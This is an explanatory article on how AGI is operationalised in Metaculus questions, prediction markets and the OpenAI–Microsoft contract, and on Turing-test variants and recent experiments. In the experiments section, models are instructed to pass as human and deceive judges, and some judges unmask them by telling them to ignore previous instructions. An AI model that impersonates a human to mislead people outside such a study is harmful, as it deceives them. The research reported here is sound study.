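# How AGI is defined in forecasting questions and commercial contracts

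## Why AGI needs written criteria

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, artificial intelligence that matches people across most kinds of mental work. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. The term spread in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who wanted a name for the older aim of building a broadly capable machine. They thought their colleagues had become absorbed in single tasks, such as the chess that IBM's Deep Blue played against Garry Kasparov. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who tells this history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, adds that as robots kept struggling with physical objects, the meaning of AGI narrowed to what a person could do at a desk with an internet connection.

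A loose definition of AGI does little harm in conversation, but it causes trouble when someone has to score a prediction, pay out a bet or give up a legal right on the day AGI arrives. Forecasting sites, prediction markets and at least one very large commercial agreement all have outcomes that depend on AGI's arrival, so the people behind them have had to write down what would count as AGI.

### Two readers of one definition

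OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018, gives the best-known definition of AGI: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

Defining AGI as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work leaves open how to measure work. Suppose a system cannot lift a box but does every desk job better than the people who now hold those jobs. Suppose also that desk jobs account for 45% of the hours people work and 60% of the wages they earn (both figures are invented). The system meets the definition if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by hours, and both are reasonable readings of the definition.

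The example also depends on reading "humans" as people already in the job. The word could instead mean average adults, who would be easy to outperform at tax law, or the best living specialists. "Most" might mean 51% or nearly everything. "Systems" is plural, so a thousand narrow programs, one per trade, might qualify. It is also unclear whether a system that needs a person to check its work every hour is "highly autonomous".

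Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, calls such gaps hidden parameters and shows how much the verdict depends on them. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current AI is already AGI because it beats a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks against several families of definition. The claim held only under definitions that count task performance. It failed under those based on a psychological test battery or on speed of learning, and could not be judged under economic definitions without data on machines replacing workers. One person did all the scoring, so the individual verdicts carry limited weight, but the disagreement among them is more credible because the definitions measure different things. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*,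 rate the Charter's wording "not assessable", arguing that any test of it would have to cover an ever-growing set of tasks.

OpenAI has done little to narrow the choice. Another of its pages, *Our vision for the future of AGI*, describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which a system might satisfy without doing anyone's job. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, restates the company's mission to make AGI benefit all of humanity but doesn't define the term. Yet the Charter makes a commitment that depends on what counts as AGI. If a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start helping it, on terms the two would work out case by case.

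Written criteria can ensure that two people who give different dates for AGI are talking about the same event. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat AGI as a family of related concepts and trace some of the disagreement about its arrival to differing definitions. They also find that people who share a definition and look at the same data still disagree a lot, so written criteria would not make forecasters agree about dates.

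### The parts of a resolution criterion

The usual remedy for a vague concept is an operational definition, which replaces the concept with something observable, such as a test score or a payment. *Suggest Questions For Metaculus/ACX Forecasting Contest*, a call for questions on the popular blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example. "Will Congress do a good job?" has no checkable answer, so the question instead becomes whether Congress's approval rating will be above 40% on December 1, 2026. Because pollsters may report different ratings, the question also specifies which one counts, the first update to the *New York Times* approval tracker after that date.

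Resolution criteria are the written rules that state what must happen for a forecasting question or a market to settle, and how it settles. A complete set has six parts. The table shows them for a question about measles cases reported by the CDC, the US public health agency. The question comes from *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents wrote and resolved 1,499 forecasting questions. The last column tries to fill in the same six parts for the Charter's sentence.

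| Part | Measles question | Charter definition |
|---|---|---|
| Event | US measles cases in 2025 | Systems outperform humans at economically valuable work |
| Threshold | At least 2,000 | "Most" |
| Admissible evidence | The CDC's reported count | None named |
| Deadline | December 31, 2025 (UTC) | None |
| Resolver | Three AI agents, plus a fourth if they disagree | None named |
| Rule for unclear cases | Annul the question | None |

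OpenAI did not write its Charter to settle bets, so the Charter's definition of AGI did not need to be precise. Anyone who uses that definition for a bet has to specify the details it leaves out.

Any of the parts can fail on its own. The event may be vague. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?", which could reasonably refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these could arrive months apart. The evidence may be missing. An expert checked 100 of Bosse and colleagues' questions by hand, and three needed annulment, all because the data were unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had stopped data collection. The criteria may also allow too many sources. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) describes a market on AI model rankings that the researchers dropped from their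 trading experiment because the public leaderboards can disagree on a given day, so the operator's choice of leaderboard would decide who got paid.

Sometimes an event ends in a way that nobody foresaw. The organisers of the 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners, but the betting market on the event could mark only one outcome as true, according to *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025).

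Metaculus's *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the political scientist Philip Tetlock's Clairvoyance Test. A question passes if someone who could see the future perfectly could say definitively whether its criteria came true. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask what you meant. The guidelines suggest replacing it with several measurable questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050. "Will AGI exist by 2030?" fails for the same reason, and Metaculus tries to fix this with a long list of tests in its own AGI questions.

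### What hangs on the answer

Metaculus is a website where thousands of people post probabilities for future events. It combines them into a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts, and scores each member once the outcome is known. In the site's worked example, a member who forecast 80% on all five days of a question that resolved Yes earned 70 points, and one who forecast 60% on three of the days earned 15. Tournaments pay cash prizes, but ordinary questions put at stake only members' track records and the usefulness of the public forecast, which reviews such as RAND's cite as evidence about AGI.

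Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. If two careful people read the same text differently, one of them will probably get a bad score through no fault of their own. Only the site's administrators can resolve questions, except for a few of the most important, which go to a named Resolution Council. A question resolves as Ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and as Annulled when the facts are clear but the question's text doesn't cover them. Forecasters receive no score in either case. Bosse and colleagues put the site's historical annulment rate at about 8%, even though moderators had already reviewed those questions.

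On a prediction market, people trade contracts instead of stating probabilities. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of about 30%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Manifold uses play money, and the person who writes a market there usually settles it too. On Polymarket, a participant proposes the outcome, which stands unless somebody challenges it within a set window. If somebody does, holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the answer, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026).

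Strictly, then, the price is the chance that the resolver will decide on Yes. In 2025 Polymarket traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. Omelchenko's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet* reports that the rules gave dates, required an authentic photo or video, and relied on a "consensus of credible reporting". Several major outlets described his outfit at a NATO meeting on June 24 as a suit, but some traders argued that it did not meet the definition. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that the market first resolved to Yes and then, after a dispute and UMA's intervention, to No. People looking at the same photograph disagreed about whether it showed a suit, and they are unlikely to agree more readily about AGI without written criteria.

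Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch*, found formal challenges in only 0.31% of the Polymarket markets whose dispute history they could observe, but those markets carried 5.8% of all trading volume in their sample.

In a contract, whether AGI has been achieved can determine rights and payments. For years, OpenAI's agreements with its investor Microsoft provided that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, writes that such a deal needs "something a little more concrete" than the Charter's sentence, and the companies later adopted a test reportedly based on profit. Two companies in a licence dispute lack the option a forecasting site has of annulling a bad question, which causes only some annoyance.

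Economists who study contracts distinguish outcomes that the parties can observe from outcomes that an outsider, such as a court, can verify. AGI might well be observable but unverifiable, because the engineers on both sides could be privately sure of it and still have no proof to show a judge. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (Adegbenro, 2026) applies the distinction to betting with a measure called settlement legibility, which scores how readily people can word, source and settle a question. On a scale from 0 to 4, sports markets about Africa and Latin America averaged 3.99 and elections 3.98. Security and conflict averaged 0.67, because words like "control", "invasion" and "ceasefire" call for a contested judgement. Deciding whether a system is AGI calls for the same kind of judgement.

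### Proxies and how they miss

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for what one wants to know, as an approval rating is for the quality of Congress. Criteria built on proxies can produce false positives, when a system that is not generally intelligent meets them, and false negatives, when a generally intelligent system does not.

Both errors also occur in questions on other subjects. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (Gil, 2021) describes a market on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. It did, but the market resolved to No because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which declined to give it. *Best practices for question writing* gives an example of the opposite error, a question about a deadly incident in the South China Sea. The question was meant to cover a political clash, but under its wording a battleship accidentally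 running over a fishing boat would also have counted.

The same guide describes a subtler problem that matters for AI. A very capable system can leave a test unpassed because nobody has tried it on the test. For example, the answer to when a program will play the video game Angry Birds better than any human may depend mostly on whether anyone competent enters the yearly competition.

In the missile case, everyone could agree afterwards that the market had got it wrong. Metaculus relies on that kind of agreement in its checklist for moderators. Under that checklist, a question tracks the true answer unless its author specifies otherwise, and the named source is only a means of finding that answer. With AGI, there is no accepted true answer to check the proxy against. Calling a result a false positive assumes a particular view of what AGI is, so people will generally agree only in clear cases,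 such as a program that passes one exam and can do nothing else.

Gil also explains how a poor proxy harms both the people who ask forecasting questions and the people who answer them. Forecasters who notice that the written criteria differ from what the asker meant will predict whether the criteria will be met, so the asker gets a good answer to a different question. Those who miss the difference will predict what the asker meant, and they lose points or money when the question is resolved by the written criteria. A published probability of "AGI by 2030" may therefore reflect a good deal of expert opinion about how the criteria are worded.

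Criteria closer to the concept of AGI tend to be harder to judge. An exam score is easy to check but may have little to do with general intelligence, while "matches people at most mental work" is closer to the intended meaning but leaves the judging to someone's discretion. Gil thinks precise criteria usually serve forecasters better, but that when a precise proxy seems likely to diverge from the concept, it can be better to leave the criteria deliberately somewhat loose and have a trusted arbiter apply them. Forecasters then also have to predict how the arbiter will rule, and when the stakes are high, the arbiter becomes a target for pressure.

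More detailed rules do not necessarily prevent disputes. Mahrous and Di Pietro found that each additional grade level of reading difficulty in a market's rules was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Markets with any clause for edge cases had 3.8 times the odds of those without, probably because writers add such clauses when they expect trouble. Among markets with these clauses, fuller coverage was associated with fewer disputes. These are correlations and may not hold for any particular AGI market, but they suggest that a writer who adds many conditions to define a difficult concept should cover the likely cases thoroughly and in plain words to reduce the risk of a dispute.

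Gil and the Metaculus guidelines both recommend easing the trade-off by asking about several proxies at once and looking at the pattern. This divides forecasters' attention and leaves readers to decide what the pattern means. That is tolerable for someone who wants to be informed, but a market has to pay one side and a licence has to either lapse or continue, so both need a yes-or-no answer.

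## What the two Metaculus AGI questions require

Metaculus members have been forecasting the arrival of AGI since 2020 under two questions, each of which defines it by four tests. A member with the username Anthony opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (question 3479) on January 18, 2020. Matthew Barnett opened *When will the first general AI system be devised* (question 5121), which sets harder tests, on August 23 of that year. Forecasters tend to call the two the weak question and the strong question. By October 2025, about 1,700 people had made predictions on the first and 1,800 on the second.

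Anthony wrote the weak question because expert surveys had produced a wide range of dates, which he hoped Metaculus forecasters could narrow. His background note, reproduced in Our World in Data's March 2023 copy of *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), cites a survey in which half of AI researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2040. One in five thought the chance would not reach 50% until 2100 or later.

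Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* includes the terms of the strong question in a copy of the page from March 15, 2026. The terms also appear in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a market that copies the question and is meant to resolve the same way.

| | Weak question (3479) | Strong question (5121) |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Anthony | Matthew Barnett |
| Opened | January 18, 2020 | August 23, 2020 |
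| Human comparison | Tasks a typical college-educated person can do easily | Tasks at least some humans can do |
| Conversation | Reliably passes a Turing test, in which judges try to tell machine from person, at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize for chatbots | Reliably passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio |
| Language or knowledge | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, sentence puzzles that depend on common sense | 90% average on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects |
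| Mathematics or code | 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, from images of the pages | 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with one answer per problem |
| Game or robot | Explores all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after under 100 hours of play | Assembles a 1:8 model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from instructions a person could read |
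| Evidence that suffices | A demonstration, or a confident and credible statement by the developers | Either of those, or a committee's ruling; one demonstration is enough for the conversation and for the car |
| Who judges | If people disagree, a majority of the author and two AI experts he picks | The same kind of committee; Metaculus administrators judge the design of the conversation test |

A system passes or fails by the thresholds, and the comparisons with humans only describe the tests, rather loosely. The weak question sets its mathematics threshold at a level that three quarters of SAT takers fall below, so it is doubtful that people can meet it "easily". In the strong question, some humans can do each task, but probably nobody can do all of them, since hardly anyone could average 90% across subjects as different as law and virology. A system that scored 88% in every subject would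 fail, even though it would know more than almost any individual.

Under both questions, a developer's confident, credible statement that an existing system can meet the criteria counts as much as a demonstration. Neither question defines "credible". The statement must be about the four tests, so a company's announcement that it has achieved AGI is not enough on its own.

The committee has more power in the strong question. In the weak question, it rules only on disputed systems, but in the strong one its verdict alone can resolve the question, even before anyone has demonstrated all four abilities. The strong question's author has one vote and picks the other two voters, which gives him considerable control over the verdict. Both questions close around 2200, when neither author will be available to choose a committee, so Metaculus's administrators or its Resolution Council would presumably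 step in.

### One system for all four tests

Passing each test with a separate program would be a poor sign of general intelligence, even if an engineer joined a chatbot, an exam solver and a game player with a switch that sent each task to the right one. Anthony observes in the background note that narrow systems were already tackling speech recognition, translation and even driving.

Both questions therefore require a "single unified software system". In the weak question's examples, the system can explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and name objects while it plays the video game. Barnett kept the paragraph almost word for word but replaced the game with the model car. Both texts say that the explanations are meant to show some connection between the part that talks and the part that plays or builds, not to test introspection.

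Results from different systems therefore can't be counted together. If one company's model has the best exam scores and another company's robot builds the Ferrari, the strong question stays open. The same is true of two models from one company, unless somebody combines them into something that counts as a single system.

It is hard to say how far the rule allows separate programs to be combined. An engineer could connect a specialised game-playing program to a language model and send the language model a running log of moves and objects. The language model could then describe the game fluently, which would satisfy the example in the text, even though the rule is supposed to exclude this kind of assembly. A committee would have to examine how the system works internally, which companies often keep private.

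Most AI products now come with a harness, the software around a model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions. Because the questions are about a software system rather than a model, a harness can probably count as part of the system. A model that writes its own code to move a robot arm seems to qualify, but careful judges might well disagree about one that hands the job to a separately trained robot controller.

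### Do four tasks show general intelligence?

Critics of both questions object that passing a list of narrow tasks, however long, does not show that a system is general. The unity requirement does not answer this objection, because it restricts how a system fits together but barely restricts how it is trained. A company could train one neural network on commonsense puzzles, SAT mathematics and *Montezuma's Revenge*. It would do all of these and could talk about them, so it would be unified in any ordinary sense, but it might be no better than before at anything else. Neither list tests whether a system can run a project for months or discover something new.

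The reply is that the tests were meant to be signs of general intelligence, not its components. In January 2020 no system came close to doing all four of the weak question's tasks, and the tasks differ enough that a general system seemed the most likely kind to manage them all. Someone could in principle have built a machine for just those four tasks, but few people had a reason to.

How strongly a pass on the tests indicates generality depends on how often a system that isn't general would pass them. Suppose someone starts with even odds that a system is general, and thinks a general system would pass all four tests 80% of the time. If other systems would pass 1% of the time, a pass raises the probability of generality from 50% to about 99% (0.80 divided by 0.81). If they would pass 40% of the time, a pass raises it only to 67% (0.80 divided by 1.20). The percentages are invented, but the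 reply to the critics works only if systems that aren't general would rarely pass, and the critics are describing a case where they often would.

Evidence since 2020 has strengthened the critics' case. Language models trained on enormous amounts of general text achieved high exam scores well before they could do most jobs. In *Forecasting AGI*, a 2025 survey of the available AGI forecasts, Alvin Ånestrand pointed to OpenAI's model o3, which answered 87.7% of a set of graduate-level science questions correctly. Ånestrand judged that such systems still could not act independently enough to replace all remote workers, and concluded that the first system to meet the strong criteria would not necessarily be AGI. AI agents have improved a great deal since then, but the systems of 2025 showed that a model can score well on exams without being able to do most jobs.

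Ånestrand also anticipated the opposite error, in which AGI has arrived by many definitions but the strong question is still open. This could happen if a system can do every purely intellectual task a person can do before any system can assemble the car.

The objection is weakest against the conversation tests, particularly the strong question's. A judge with two hours can teach the machine a card game invented that morning, send it a photograph of a broken bicycle and ask for a repair plan, then return to something it said an hour earlier. Nobody can train a system for those specific tasks in advance because the judge chooses them. Much of the evidence for generality therefore comes from one of the four conditions, and its strength depends on how hard the judges try. If they only make small talk, the conversation test adds little evidence, and the critics are mostly right about the other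 three conditions.

One Manifold user has turned the disagreement into a market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, which will resolve after the strong question does. It resolves Yes if its creator then finds it "absurd" to call the system that satisfied the strong question AGI, and No if the creator is comfortable with the name. As a rough guide, the creator would ask whether anything fundamental stops the system from running a company, developing medicines or fighting a war, and if unsure may poll a few AI safety researchers. Traders are therefore forecasting one person's judgement of generality, which Metaculus's tests were supposed to make unnecessary. The market stood at 76% in April 2026, but hardly anyone had traded on it, so the figure reflects only a few people's opinions.

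### The arithmetic of four conditions

Because one system has to meet all four conditions, the chance of resolution by a given date is lower than a quick look at the separate conditions suggests. Suppose a forecaster thinks that the best system of 2030 has a 90% chance of meeting each condition. If the four outcomes are independent, so that success on one gives no information about the others, the chance of meeting all four is

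0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66, or about 66%.

If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, a system that meets one condition meets them all, and the chance of meeting all four is 90%. If the failures never coincide, the four 10% chances of failure add up to 40%, so the chance of meeting all four falls below 66%, to 60%.

The requirements are probably partly dependent on one another. Language models tend to improve at conversation, exams and programming together, so a forecaster who is wrong about one is likely to be wrong about the others in the same direction. Assembling the model car is less closely tied to the others because it also depends on cameras, robot hands and the control of small movements.

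When the probabilities are unequal, the lowest one has the most effect on the joint probability. With chances of 98%, 97%, 95% and 50%, the joint probability is about 45% if the conditions are independent, and it can't exceed 50% even if they aren't. A forecaster should then spend most of the available time on the fourth condition, because revising the first from 98% to 99% would barely change the result.

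These probabilities concern what a system could do, but the questions resolve on what somebody demonstrates or credibly states. The joint probability must therefore be multiplied by the chance that, if a capable system exists, someone will test it or vouch for it in time. If that chance is 70%, the 66% falls to 46% and the 90% to 63%. The chance could easily be lower, because a proper adversarial test needs judges, human participants and two hours for each conversation, and an AI company gains little commercially from a system that can pass as a person or assemble a model Ferrari. However, a developer could skip the tests and simply state that its system is capable, which takes almost no effort if people believe it.

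For questions that stay open until about 2200, the need for someone to test a system or describe it as meeting the criteria mostly affects the resolution date, because somebody will probably do so eventually. If a capable system appears in 2028 but nobody does this until 2031, a forecaster who correctly predicted when the technology would arrive would still be wrong by three years.

### How the wording has changed

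The weak question's title originally asked about the first "artificial general intelligence" system, not "weakly general" AI, and the web address of its Metaculus page still contains that title. The body of the question also defined "an artificial general intelligence" where it now defines an "AI system". The wording had changed by March 2023, when the copy from Our World in Data carried the new title, but the four tests stayed the same. The correction was sensible because people who saw only the headline had been quoting the forecast as a date for full AGI.

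Another change did affect one of the tests. In the March 2023 copy, a system had to have fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data, although it could practise on other mathematics problems if they were "arguably distinct". Later quotations of the condition end with the requirement to work from images of the pages, so the limit appears to have been dropped. It was nearly unworkable, because companies train language models on huge collections of internet text, which contain plenty of old exams, and seldom publish a full list of the contents. A system that could do the mathematics might therefore never have qualified. Removing the limit does mean that a system may get some answers right because it has seen them before.

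The strong question's criteria have changed since Barnett opened it in August 2020. Its list of tests now includes MMLU, released in September 2020, and APPS, released in May 2021. The current list must therefore date from at least nine months after the question opened, and the earliest forecasts used different criteria. In Longterm Wiki's copy, the link to the Ferrari kit leads to a page archived on January 9, 2025, so someone edited the text on or after that date.

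The strong question also once required at least 75% in every MMLU subject, as well as a 90% average. Both thresholds appear in the text on Manifold, and Ånestrand quoted them in 2025, but by March 15, 2026, only the average remained. MMLU has 57 subjects, so if each counts equally, a system could now average 90% by scoring 91% in 56 of them and 34% in the last, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions. The old text would have ruled that system out. Dropping the minimum is odd for a question about general ability, because it was the only rule on the list that directly penalised a gap in a system's knowledge.

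Manifold's market is supposed to resolve by the same criteria as Metaculus, but its page still shows the old minimum. If the first system to meet Metaculus's strong criteria scores below that minimum in one subject, the market's resolver will have to choose between following Metaculus and following the text that traders read.

Both known changes to the thresholds and conditions made the tests easier to meet. People who made predictions under the stricter wording can update them, but many don't come back to a question for years.

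### Whether either question has resolved

Neither question is known to have resolved as of December 2026, but the latest evidence for each is older than that. The weak question was open in late October 2025, and the strong question was open on March 15, 2026. The Manifold market about the strong question cannot resolve until that question does, and it still showed a live probability in April 2026.

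A question can remain open even if an existing system could pass. Under both texts, the official date is the day developers or others first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the ruling comes much later. If a committee decided in 2028 that a system first described in autumn 2026 had met the criteria, the answer would be autumn 2026.

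## Conversation tests

Both Metaculus questions include a version of the Turing test. In a 1950 paper, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden machine, then decides which is which. The machine passes if judges can't reliably pick out the human. In a simpler two-party version, the judge talks to one participant and decides whether it is a person.

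Turing left most of the arrangements open. He predicted that by around the year 2000, an average judge would make the right identification no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. As *Who are you?* (2026), a study of how well AI can impersonate particular people, points out, this was only a prediction, though it is easy to mistake it for a pass mark.

The arrangements matter because the result depends on the people as well as the machine. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) draws on two decades of sociological research that used the same game to test whether outsiders can pass as members of a group. According to the paper, judges succeed when their ability to tell members from outsiders exceeds the imitator's fluency. A machine can therefore pass because it is skilful or because the judge is weak.

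More time lets a judge go back to an earlier answer and look for contradictions. A judge who knows how language models tend to fail can ask questions that target those failures, while most people will make small talk. The judge compares the machine with the human participants, so a person who gives bored one-word answers makes it easier for the machine to win. Including photographs and sound gives the machine more to get wrong. A pass mark of fooling 30% of judges is much easier to reach than one of 50%, the level that pure guessing would produce with one human and one machine.

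### Four versions

Forecasters have used at least four versions of the Turing test as a criterion for AGI, or as part of one. The weak question requires a test of the type that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a former annual chatbot contest. The strong question requires a two-hour "adversarial" test, in which the judges do their best to expose the machine. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the strong question, published a more detailed version in July 2022, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022). The oldest of the four is a bet between the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expects a machine to pass by the end of 2029, and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, who doesn't. *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules.

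| | Loebner silver type (weak question) | Two-hour adversarial (strong question) | Long, informed, adversarial (Barnett, 2022) | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 25 minutes per judge in 2018 | Two hours | At least two consecutive hours | Two hours per judge with each participant |
| Judges | Reasonably well informed, as Metaculus reads it | Anyone, with instructions to ask hard questions and expose the machine | Experts on current AI and how it fails | Three people chosen by the bet's committee |
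| Human participants | Volunteers trying to seem human | No instructions given | Experts on AI, trying to prove they are human | Strangers to the judges, told to be as human as possible; may invent life stories |
| Media | Text | Text, images and audio | Any, if natural language is allowed | Text |
| Pass mark | Fool half the judges | None stated | At least half the judges rate the AI more human than at least 20% of the humans | Two of three judges call it human, and its median rank equals or beats that of two of the three humans |

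The Loebner column describes only one year of the contest. In 2009 the judges had five-minute chats, according to Language Log's *Our love was real!* (2009). By 2018 the finals had four rounds, and in each round a judge questioned one program and one human for 25 minutes, according to *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a forum post from May 2023. The organisers ran the contest once more in 2019, without judges, and then ended it. The contest never had much standing among researchers. In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, Shieber (1993) argued after the first edition that the contest had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

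Metaculus' *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021) resolved as Ambiguous because the contest ended. The weak question can still resolve because it only asks for a test of the same type, but it doesn't specify which year's format counts. Metaculus administrators have partly clarified this. In transcripts from past contests, judges put Winograd schemas to the chatbots, so the administrators read the condition as "an adversarial test conducted by reasonably well informed judges", which excludes judges with little or no knowledge of the field.

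Replying to a post that cited his earlier criteria, Barnett called them out of date and said he believed his 2022 version offered a "more thorough, and clearer definition of AGI". The strong question requires a well-designed test but does not specify who the judges should be, what the human participants should do or how many judges the machine has to fool. An organiser could use unmotivated participants and judges who had never used a chatbot, and still claim to have followed most of the text. In the 2022 version, everybody involved must be an expert on current AI and must try to make the machine lose. That version also drops the exams, the programming problems and the model car, so Barnett evidently thought that a hard enough conversation could define AGI without them.

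The later version is looser in two ways. It accepts any format that includes natural language, so a text-only test would qualify. It also counts a test as long if the AI communicates "with judges" for two consecutive hours, so eight judges could arguably talk to it for 15 minutes each.

The test's pass mark is more lenient than it looks. With five human participants, 20% of them is one person, so the AI has to seem more human than at least one of them to half the judges. In Barnett's example, the AI passes if at least half the judges pick a human as their best guess for the impostor, even if the other half correctly identify the AI. Judges guessing at random among the six participants would identify it only 17% of the time, so the AI can pass even when judges identify it about three times as often as chance. With only one human participant, the AI would have to seem more human than that person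 to half the judges, which is the usual 50% mark. The organiser can therefore make the test easier by inviting more humans.

In the bet, each judge ranks the machine and three people from least to most human, and the machine has to do at least as well as two of the people. If all four were equally convincing, their ranks would depend on luck, so even a perfect imitator would fail a fair share of trials. A session has at least three trials, and the rules don't specify how many the machine has to pass.

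In 2014, the press reported that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), which puts the stake in Kurzweil's bet at $20,000, Kurzweil found the program lacking, posted a transcript to show why, and predicted a long period of dubious claims. His verdict is more believable because it went against his own side of the bet.

### What experiments have found

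The best evidence on how current models do comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen released a first version of their results in 2025. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants, who took turns as judge and as human witness. Each judge questioned a person and an AI system side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes. A typical conversation had eight messages, so a judge could ask each side about four questions. In 2026 they repeated the experiment with 205 new online participants and a fixed time of 15 minutes.

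Some models received a short instruction to convince the judge that they were human, along with background on the game and recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives the share of games in which the judge mistook the machine for the human.

| System | Five minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | Not tested |
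| GPT-5 with persona | Not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 21% | Not tested |

The experiment included ELIZA to check that the judges were paying attention. A system passes if judges do no better than chance, so any system would pass if the judges guessed at random. The judges identified ELIZA as the machine about three times in four, which means they weren't all guessing. Still, online participants chose ELIZA as the human in 27% of its games, close to the 30% implied by Turing's prediction. Some judges chose it because they thought an AI would never be so rude.

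The persona roughly doubled GPT-4.5's success rate without making the model more capable, which makes it harder to treat the score as a measure of intelligence. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs instructions of some kind, and that a model has to beat real people to score above 50%, which it could hardly do with slang alone. Both points are fair, but the models could not work out for themselves how to seem human, and a generally intelligent system probably should be able to.

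The results also depended on the judges. LLaMa with the persona won 65% of its games against the online participants but only 45% against the undergraduates, who could ask each other about life on campus. Judges most often made small talk, which came up in 61% of games, while only 12% included questions about knowledge or reasoning. The judges who did best typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the other side to ignore its previous instructions. Few judges tried either, and the successful ones may have been better judges in general.

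GPT-4.5 would have had a good claim to the silver medal under the Loebner rules of 2009, which used five-minute chats. The conversations were too short for the 2018 format, even in the 15-minute experiment, and the judges did not qualify under the Metaculus administrators' reading. The results are even weaker evidence about the two-hour versions. Online judges given 15 minutes still did no better than chance against LLaMa, but it won 56% of those games, down from 65% of the five-minute games, so extra time may help judges somewhat, and an expert might use it better.

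Segersven and Henttonen ran a longer test in May 2026. They expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English and spoken Finnish differs considerably from written Finnish. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. At the end, 17 of the 36 judges correctly picked the human, 16 picked the machine and three were undecided, so the model passed by the standard the researchers had registered in advance.

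This nominally matches the length of the Loebner finals, and the longest games approached two hours. But the judges asked a median of only five questions, partly because each was also answering someone else's questions in the same session. The software also told the model to write about as many words as the human had, which removed a clue judges would normally have. With 36 games, the results are consistent with a true judge accuracy of about two-thirds. The test therefore provides evidence mainly on the weak question and only a little on the strong one.

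The Finnish judges did worst when they relied on language, because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a person and the model was good at it. Questions aimed at the known limits of language models worked better, though judges asked few of them and the difference was of borderline statistical significance. In an earlier test among rock climbers, which Segersven and Henttonen also describe, a model used the right slang and got the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear. These results are consistent with the idea that informed judges are harder to fool, but they don't show how much harder.

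Jones and Bergen say future researchers could try tests of an hour or more, and tests with expert judges. Barnett's later version requires both in the same test, and nobody is known to have combined them.

### Tests that nobody runs

An AI company could easily afford to run trials under the Kurzweil–Kapor rules, so cost is not the problem. In each trial, three judges each interview four participants, three of them human, for two hours per participant. This takes 24 hours of the judges' time and 18 hours of the human participants' time, so three trials take 126 hours. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, that time would cost about $25,000.

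Nobody wants the answer enough to organise the test. Researchers largely abandoned the Turing test as a formal benchmark years ago, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026). Companies also have little commercial reason to run it, and a pass might embarrass them. Jones, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, calls the test "a game about lying for the models" and adds that they seem to be really good at it.

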